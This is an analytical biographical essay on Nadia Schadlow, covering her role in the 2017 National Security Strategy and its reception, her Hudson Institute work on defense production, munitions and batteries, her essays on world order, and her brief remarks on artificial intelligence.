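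Some passages in the third pillar closely resemble Schadlow's earlier work. The National Security Strategy criticizes the American habit of seeing countries as either "at peace" or "at war" when the world is "an arena of continuous competition," the theme of her essays since 2012, and one heading is "Competitive Diplomacy." The strategy also criticizes the belief that the United States could win every war quickly and from a distance, and calls for forces large enough to "consolidate military gains." Schadlow had argued both points in her book.

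These parallels suggest she brought much of the argument with her. Her views were close to McMaster's, however, as Axios noted at the time, so she may not have been its only source. She also credits Trump with the focus on China, saying he was already describing the problem in those terms. Border security, sovereignty and complaints about trade were also his themes, and had little place in her earlier writing.

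### The innovation base and artificial intelligence

The 2017 strategy introduced the term "National Security Innovation Base," according to *Trump Administration Releases National Security Strategy*, a notice from USITO, a trade group for American technology companies in China. The White House defined it as "the American network of knowledge, capabilities, and people" that turns ideas into innovations and discoveries into commercial products, and protects and enhances the American way of life. The network includes universities, the national laboratories and private companies, so it is broader than the defense industrial base (the plants and suppliers that make military equipment), which the strategy describes as a critical element of it.

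The definition is wider because much of the technology in weapons systems originates in universities and many kinds of businesses, so a government that guards only its arms makers can lose it elsewhere. The 2017 National Security Strategy says that competitors such as China steal American intellectual property worth hundreds of billions of dollars every year, and that some rivals also gain access to experts and facilities by largely legal means.

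The 2017 National Security Strategy proposed strengthening the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks, and increasing counterintelligence efforts to stop theft. It also said the government would consider restricting visas for science and engineering students from certain countries. Such restrictions were in tension with another aim of the same pillar, to attract inventive people to the United States. The strategy acknowledged the importance of recruiting the best technical workers but gave no rule for deciding when security should come first.

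The 2017 National Security Strategy lists artificial intelligence in the second pillar's discussion of research, as the last of eight examples of emerging technologies that the United States would prioritize. The others include encryption, gene editing and advanced computing. The strategy then singles out AI as a field that is "progressing rapidly," with applications from self-driving cars to autonomous weapons. The measures that follow apply to technology in general and include faster hiring and security clearances for technical staff, partnerships between the Defense Department and private companies, and quicker use of new inventions. None deals with the risks of AI or with human control of autonomous weapons. In the introduction, the strategy gives more space to data, which it compares to energy as something that would shape the country's prosperity and strategic position.

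### Reception

Critics disagreed about whether the strategy was new. Emma Ashford and Joshua Shifrinson, two scholars who wanted the United States to do less abroad, argued in the Texas National Security Review roundtable that it was neither realist nor restrained. They thought it continued the policy of every administration since the Cold War of keeping the United States the world's dominant power. As evidence, they quoted similar promises to work with allies in George W. Bush's 2006 strategy and Barack Obama's 2015 strategy. Obama's administration had also said that it would "manage competition" with China "from a position of strength." Cordesman also found "far more continuity than change," but this reassured him because he took it to mean that "America First" was not isolationism.

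In the same roundtable, Zack Cooper and Mira Rapp-Hooper saw a possible turning point on China. They welcomed the decision to give up earlier administrations' hope that China would become a "responsible stakeholder" in the international system. These readings are compatible, because the aim of American leadership had hardly changed, but the drafters had dropped an assumption about how China would respond to it. The change was narrower than some accounts of the strategy suggest, since the Obama administration had already written about competing with China.

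Cordesman complained mainly that the document contained no strategy. He found no plans, costs or timetables in the part on military strength, and wrote that "there is no there there." He called the proposed actions on the innovation base "particularly weak," because governments had wanted to protect it since at least the first Bush administration but had always struggled to find effective measures and the money to pay for them. He added that Bush and Obama had done no better.

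Schadlow told Statecraft that too much detail would make a national strategy very long, and that choices such as how to divide money between drones and aircraft carriers belong in the Pentagon's strategy and later documents. In her view, a national strategy gives officials political cover. A homeland security secretary who wants money for a border wall, for instance, can point to a page where the president asks for one. She also thinks that putting all the goals in one place lets people argue about trade-offs. But that is hard to do when the goals have no costs or order of priority attached. The 2017 National Security Strategy states that the United States must "compete continuously" across all its contests, and it is no clearer than her 2014 essay about which ones the country could neglect.

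Other contributors to the roundtable focused on their own fields. Ben Buchanan, writing on cybersecurity, criticized the failure to address Russia's operations against the American electoral system. The National Security Strategy states that Russia interferes in the politics of countries around the world, but does not discuss the 2016 election. Bryan McGrath wanted more about sea power. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, praised the emphasis on rebuilding the military and hoped it would lead to larger defense budgets.

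The most persistent criticism was that Trump did not speak or act in line with his own strategy. He introduced it himself in a speech, a job that presidents had usually left to their national security advisers. Two days later, Julianne Smith, a former adviser to Vice President Biden, told Carnegie Council (2017) that it was hard to find the document's main ideas in the speech, which she thought contained a lot of self-flattery. The New York Times pointed out that the text conflicted with Trump's often warm relations with the leaders of China and Russia. On trade, Phil Levy, an economist in the roundtable, wrote that the drafters wanted to work with allies to confront China, but the administration had so far worked with China "while attacking allies and partners."

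Schadlow answered such criticism in the interview that CBS News reported a year after the strategy's release. She said Trump had a "huge imprint" on the document, and that anyone who read his speeches from before and after he took office would find their philosophy in it. In her view, "America First" meant advancing American interests and values, which democratic allies largely shared, so she saw no conflict between the slogan and alliances. She also said much of the work on the strategy's priority actions was under way, but that the White House did not control implementation because the departments had the money and the people.

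This answers well the suggestion that the staff wrote a strategy the president did not believe in, at least on borders, trade and sovereignty. It is a weaker answer to Levy, who complained about what the administration did. The limits of White House power do not explain that conduct either, because a president chooses how to talk to allies and to the leaders of China and Russia.

### What later strategies kept

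Schadlow has often pointed to the Biden administration's strategy as evidence that the 2017 one lasted. She told Federal Newswire that Biden's strategy still called China a significant strategic competitor and repeated much of the earlier language, including on China's use of economic power to coerce other countries. She said the Biden administration also continued many of the policies begun in 2017 and wanted more manufacturing at home. The two large differences she saw were that Biden's team treated climate change as an existential threat, which gave it a reason to seek China's cooperation, and that it had more faith in multilateral institutions, while the Trump team had been open to other kinds of coalitions. She told The Wire China, in *Trump 2.0's National Security Strategy*, that the December 2025 strategy also showed continuity on China.

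Schadlow is judging her own team's work here, and the Biden administration could have reached a similar policy independently. China's military growth and trade practices gave any administration reasons to compete with it, and the Obama administration had begun to say so in 2015. Still, the Biden administration kept the 2017 strategy's central judgment on China despite strong political incentives to discard a Trump document.

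## Hudson Institute: industry, technology and artificial intelligence

Schadlow left the White House in April 2018 and was speaking at Hudson Institute events by June 2019. Hudson currently describes her as a senior fellow who works "at the intersection of strategy, national security, and technology." In her first years there, she mostly discussed alliances, the coronavirus pandemic and rivalry with China. She now spends much more time on what the United States can manufacture.

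She explained the change in *Nadia Schadlow and Stephen Rodriguez*, an episode of the podcast Building the Base, which apparently dates from December 2024. She called herself "relatively new to the defense industrial space" and said that drafting the 2017 strategy had shown her how vulnerable American defense production was. She partly blamed American planners' assumption after the Cold War that wars would be short. They also stopped preparing to fight two major wars at once. A government that expects short wars has little reason to pay for factories that could replace what its forces use up in a long one.

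Hudson's page lists 15 events with Schadlow in 2025 and 2026, more than half of them about defense production, its financing or its supply chains. In February 2026 she interviewed Michael Cadenazzi, the assistant secretary of war for industrial base policy. (The Trump administration now calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) In June her guest was James Mismash, the official responsible for bringing more companies into defense work, and in November it was Mike Rogers, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee. An October conference covered energetics, the explosives and propellants used in warheads and missiles. These events show that Schadlow has access to the people who make industrial policy, but not whether they take her advice.

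### Explosives and critical minerals

In April 2022, Schadlow and Brady Helwig, then a Hudson research associate, published *Ukraine War Shows America Could Be Outgunned Without Investing in Energetics* in the trade publication Breaking Defense. They argued that better energetics can extend the range of some missiles by 40 percent or more, so that troops can fire from a safer distance, and can give a smaller weapon the same force as a larger one. They wrote that the United States had neglected the field since the end of the Cold War and still relied on many materials from the Second World War.

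Schadlow and Helwig relied mainly on a 2018 Pentagon study, which found that China was the only supplier or a primary supplier of several critical energetic materials. Of 198 companies lower in the munitions supply chain, 98 percent relied on a single source. They also cited CL-20, the most powerful non-nuclear explosive, which American scientists invented in the 1980s but only Russia and China put into wide use. Schadlow and Helwig blamed bureaucracy and complacency.

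They wanted the Pentagon to make clear that it would buy new compounds, and to reward weapons programs for greater range, speed and lethality. They suggested using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government support industries it needs for defense, to offer manufacturers loans, grants and purchase agreements. Australia and Britain could help produce and stockpile munitions under the AUKUS defense pact. They also asked for more research money, including for using artificial intelligence to find new compounds.

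The supplier figures are the best part of the argument, because losing one plant can stop a production line even if that plant is in the United States. They do not show how many of the single sources are Chinese. The essay also says that Chinese scientists published nearly seven times as many papers on energetics as Americans over five years, but this is a better measure of activity than of results. The essay does not give the cost of CL-20, which matters to an army that may need very large quantities of it.

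*DoD Needs More "Kaboom" for the Buck*, a later article in the US Naval Institute's magazine, reported some progress. The Pentagon had used the Defense Production Act to work with a maker of one important chemical, and Congress had authorized an extra $3 billion for munitions and longer contracts. But the article also reported that extensive regulation had kept anyone from building new plants for handling explosives, a problem that money alone will not solve.

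Regulation is also Schadlow's main explanation for the lack of progress on critical minerals. On Building the Base, she said that while researching her article "The Crisis of Repetition," she found official warnings about dependence on foreign minerals going back to 1980, and thought she could have started her account in the 1970s. Meanwhile, China had gained enough control to restrict exports of antimony, a metal with military uses. She blamed slow procurement and the regulatory climate, and hoped that DOGE, Trump's project for cutting government, would concentrate on regulations. She thought the defense secretary could cancel many obsolete rules just by signing a two-page list.

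Forty years of similar warnings are good evidence that officials knew about the problem, but weaker evidence that regulation caused the failure to fix it. Foreign minerals were often cheaper, and a company that can buy cheaply abroad will not open an American mine just because there is less paperwork. Schadlow seems to accept this in her other work, where she asks for public investment as well as fewer rules. She also wants the government to spend faster. She said the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital, which is meant to finance companies with useful technology, had not paid out any funds two years after it was announced.

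### The Hamilton Commission

In 2021 Hudson set up the bipartisan Hamilton Commission on Securing America's National Security Innovation Base to study industries that matter to national security. Schadlow and the historian Arthur Herman were its co-chairs. The term "national security innovation base" came from the 2017 strategy. According to Hudson Institute, the members included the Republican congressman Mike Gallagher, the Democratic congresswoman Stephanie Murphy, the Pentagon's former head of acquisition Ellen Lord, and Scott Paul, who led an association promoting American manufacturing.

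Hudson Institute's *Hamilton Commission on Securing America's National Security Innovation Base* traces the idea to Alexander Hamilton, the first treasury secretary, who wanted the United States to make its own military supplies. The Commission started with lithium-ion batteries, semiconductors and advanced composite materials. It argued that supply chains in such industries had spread abroad over two decades, and that China used the resulting dependence as leverage.

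The work on batteries produced the clearest recommendations. Schadlow, Herman and Helwig wrote the report *Powering Innovation*, and the Commission held an event of the same name in October 2021. The report's summary does not present it as a statement by the whole Commission, so the other members may not have agreed with all of it.

The report argued that China dominated the battery supply chain from mining to recycling, and that this threatened more than the American car industry. Electric vehicles could also supply power on the battlefield for drones, communications and electronic warfare, which would help small units operate far apart. The summary from Hudson Institute calls for a national battery strategy with four parts:

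- public support for mining, processing, battery production and recycling, along with agreements with friendly countries for a steady supply of minerals;
- research into substitutes for scarce minerals, new kinds of battery and better manufacturing methods;
- use of the Pentagon's own tools to secure military batteries, which have to survive harsher conditions than commercial ones;
- training for American workers, with foreign experts where necessary.

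This is a much larger role for government than Schadlow's remarks about regulation might suggest. The summary does not include the program's cost or identify which stage of the supply chain should come first. Its last recommendation also qualifies the 2017 strategy, which proposed considering visa restrictions on some foreign science students. If the United States is years behind in making batteries, many of the people who know how to make them will be foreigners.

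The Commission has no known comparable recommendations on semiconductors or composites. It may have stopped work some time ago, though Hudson does not seem to have announced its end. In April 2026 Hudson still described Schadlow as the Commission's co-chair, but by October her Hudson biography no longer mentioned the Commission. The Commission's page still names her as a chair, but it also lists Gallagher and Murphy, who have both left Congress, as members of Congress.

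### Two essays on the world order

Schadlow's best-known essay since leaving government is *The End of American Illusion*, which Foreign Affairs published shortly before the 2020 presidential election. She argued that most American policymakers since the Cold War had seen the world as they wished it to be. In her view, Trump, an outsider to the foreign policy establishment, had begun to correct their mistakes, and whoever won the election would have to keep some of his assumptions.

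In *The end of global illusion* (2020), a column for the Malaysian newspaper The Star, the economist Andrew Sheng listed the illusions Schadlow had in mind. Policymakers had believed that countries were converging on liberal values, that multilateral institutions could govern the world with American leadership, that nobody could challenge American military superiority, and that sharing technology would spread liberal ideas. Schadlow quoted the 1996 strategy in which President Clinton expected "engagement and democratic enlargement" to bring stability. In her view, rivalry had continued, and China and Russia had manipulated the rules to their advantage. Economic interdependence had brought inequality and new vulnerabilities as well as wealth.

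She had already defended Trump in April 2020, a few weeks into the pandemic. She wrote in *Critics Let Disdain for Trump Blind Them to Reality*, in RealClearPolicy, that the pandemic had proved him right in fundamental ways, particularly about China.

Sheng thought Schadlow had argued her case well. He said the West had taken about 500 years to build its institutions and could hardly expect countries with different traditions to copy them overnight. But he disagreed that Trump saw the world as it was. He accused the administration of denying the danger of climate change and celebrating its record during a pandemic that forecasters expected to kill nearly 310,000 Americans by the end of the year. He also thought it was an illusion that the United States could keep printing money to cover its deficits. His reply doesn't refute her account of the 1990s, but it weakens the case for Trump as a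 realist, since a president can be right about China and still misjudge many other issues.

*Neo-Primacy and the Pitfalls of US Strategy toward China* (Shifrinson, 2020) supports a different objection. Joshua Shifrinson, who had also criticized the 2017 strategy, did not address Schadlow's essay, but he described the same history differently. In his account, American governments in the 1990s tried to draw China into the international order, but they also built up their forces in East Asia, encouraged other countries to balance against China, and signaled that they would resist a challenge. This would make them less naive than Schadlow suggests, because they hoped engagement would work but prepared for it to fail.

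Shifrinson agreed with Schadlow that the policy had failed, and thought it had been too optimistic to expect Washington to control China's growth, but he disagreed with her about what to do next. He saw the Trump administration's policy and many Democrats' proposals as attempts to recover the dominance of the 1990s. He warned that this could make the United States look like the power trying to overturn the status quo, raise the risk of war and drive away partners. He considered the American interests that China threatened important but not vital, which left Washington more room to choose its response. But if China's control of batteries and explosives could decide a war, as Schadlow's industrial work implies, those interests are closer to vital than he allows.

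In *The Globalist Delusion* (2026), also for Foreign Affairs, Schadlow extended the argument from China to international institutions in general. She contrasted a "global first" approach, which sends the largest problems to international bodies, with one that relies on individual states. Against the global approach, she noted that greenhouse gas emissions were still rising, that no major economy was on track for its targets under the Paris climate agreement, and that record numbers of people had lost their homes. She also argued that the pandemic had exposed the failures of global health bodies, and that China had grown stronger within the international order by following its rules selectively.

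Her central claim is that only states cause these problems, suffer from them and have the money and services to solve them. She wrote that calling problems "global" hides who is responsible, as the passive voice does. According to a summary by the Mexican university UDLAP, Schadlow wants the United States to stay engaged globally but give security, economic resilience and technological strength a more deliberate place in its foreign policy.

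Schadlow is right that the United Nations has no power plants to close. But a country gets the full benefit of burning its coal and suffers only part of the climate damage, often less than other countries do, so a government that considers only its own interests will tend to burn too much. That is the usual argument for international agreements. The failure to meet the Paris targets could mean that such agreements are useless, or that this one was too weak to hold states to their promises.

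Philip Gordon, a former White House official, defended the American-led order in the same magazine four months later. In *Don't Give Up on Global Order*, Gordon (2026) credited the order with helping to prevent war between great powers, limit the spread of nuclear weapons and keep sea-lanes open. The share of people in extreme poverty fell from nearly 60 percent in 1950 to about ten percent in 2025. Gordon admitted that nuclear deterrence explained part of the peace and that the order did not by itself cause economic growth.

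The two essays conflict less than their titles suggest. Most of Gordon's examples depend on American forces and alliances, which are the work of states, while most of the failures Schadlow cites are those of large international bodies. Schadlow and Gordon disagree more sharply about Trump. She sees a coherent idea in his withdrawal from dozens of international organizations, while Gordon thinks he is destroying the trust that persuades other countries to follow the United States. Schadlow's plans for minerals and munitions also need some of that trust, because they rely on allies.

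### The December 2025 strategy

The second Trump administration released its National Security Strategy on December 4, 2025. Schadlow, who had no part in writing it, told The Wire China it was a good strategy that the main departments could support. She saw no significant change in Trump's approach to China. As in 2017, he regarded China as an unfair trader and a power trying to dominate the Indo-Pacific. He also saw it as a technological challenge, because it controlled materials that American industry needed.

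The interviewer suggested that the language had softened. The new strategy referred to a "mutually advantageous economic relationship with Beijing," and several passages that seemed to be about China did not name it. Schadlow replied that the document mentioned China 21 times. She thought the White House wanted to leave room for negotiation and a possible summit. In her view, the strategy's other goals, such as keeping the lead in technology and the world's strongest military, would require a more hawkish policy anyway, because China was an obstacle to most of them.

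She was particularly pleased with the section on Taiwan, which made deterring a war there a priority and kept the longstanding American position of not supporting unilateral changes to the status quo. She also approved of the attention to the Western Hemisphere, which she connected mainly with illegal migration. She thought this attention would also make it harder for China to gain influence near the United States.

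Schadlow's reading of the Taiwan passage is well founded. Her broader claim of continuity is partly a prediction, because she infers a hawkish policy from goals that the administration might pursue in other ways or trade against each other in a deal with Beijing. The number of times a document names China is also a poor measure of its tone. In the interview, she described herself as on "the more China hawkish side," and she had a reason to stress the parts of the text that would help hawks inside the government.

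### Artificial intelligence

When the hosts of Building the Base asked Schadlow what kept her up at night, she mentioned cooperation among American adversaries, the war between Israel and Iran, nuclear proliferation, biotechnology and, finally, AI. She said she was probably not an AI optimist: "I worry about its impacts on humanity and what it means for humanity." She had been reading *The Coming Wave* by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and reasoned that if he was a little worried, she probably should be too.

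Her fellow guest, the technology investor Stephen Rodriguez, said that society had to choose between speeding up and slowing down technology, and that people would have to develop it before they knew what to fear. Schadlow disagreed that there was a choice, saying, "I don't think we can decelerate." She expected both good and bad results, and doubted that governments could keep up, because it was hard to find examples of a government moving quickly.

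Her remarks were brief, and she did not say what harm she feared or why slowing down was impossible. They fit her complaints that the Pentagon is also too slow. But a faster Pentagon would mainly help the United States adopt AI, which is different from controlling its risks. Later in the conversation she suggested using AI to find duplicate and pointless regulations, a practical use much like the search for new explosives in her 2022 essay.

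She told The Wire China that Taiwan mattered partly because its semiconductors drive much of the world's economy. She did not discuss export controls on AI chips, data centers' electricity needs, or how much freedom to give autonomous weapons in either interview. She co-moderated a Hudson event on fusion energy in February 2026, but that does not show what she thinks about powering AI.

Hudson's other work on AI is also a poor guide to her opinions. *America's AI Challenge* (2025), Hudson's program for a conference that November, says the United States needs to "shape and win the race" in advanced technologies. The conference panels covered competition with China, AI-enhanced political control and AI on the battlefield. Schadlow did not speak there. Six days before the conference, she hosted Anthony Vinci, a former member of the Hamilton Commission, to discuss his book on AI and espionage,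 but the arguments in the book are his.

### Outside roles

Schadlow has also had several affiliations outside Hudson since 2018. She has been a visiting fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution and at MITRE. She has also worked with two organizations founded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Schmidt Futures is a philanthropic venture, and the Special Competitive Studies Project promotes American leadership in AI and other technologies. The dates of these positions are uncertain, though her role at the Special Competitive Studies Project began no earlier than 2021, when it opened.

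Of these positions, Schadlow's seat on the advisory board of Skydio is the most likely to raise a question about conflicts of interest. Skydio is an American company that makes autonomous drones and sells them to the military. She wants the Pentagon to buy commercial technology with less paperwork and looser requirements, which would benefit the company. But she had put much the same idea into the 2017 strategy before she took any of these positions.
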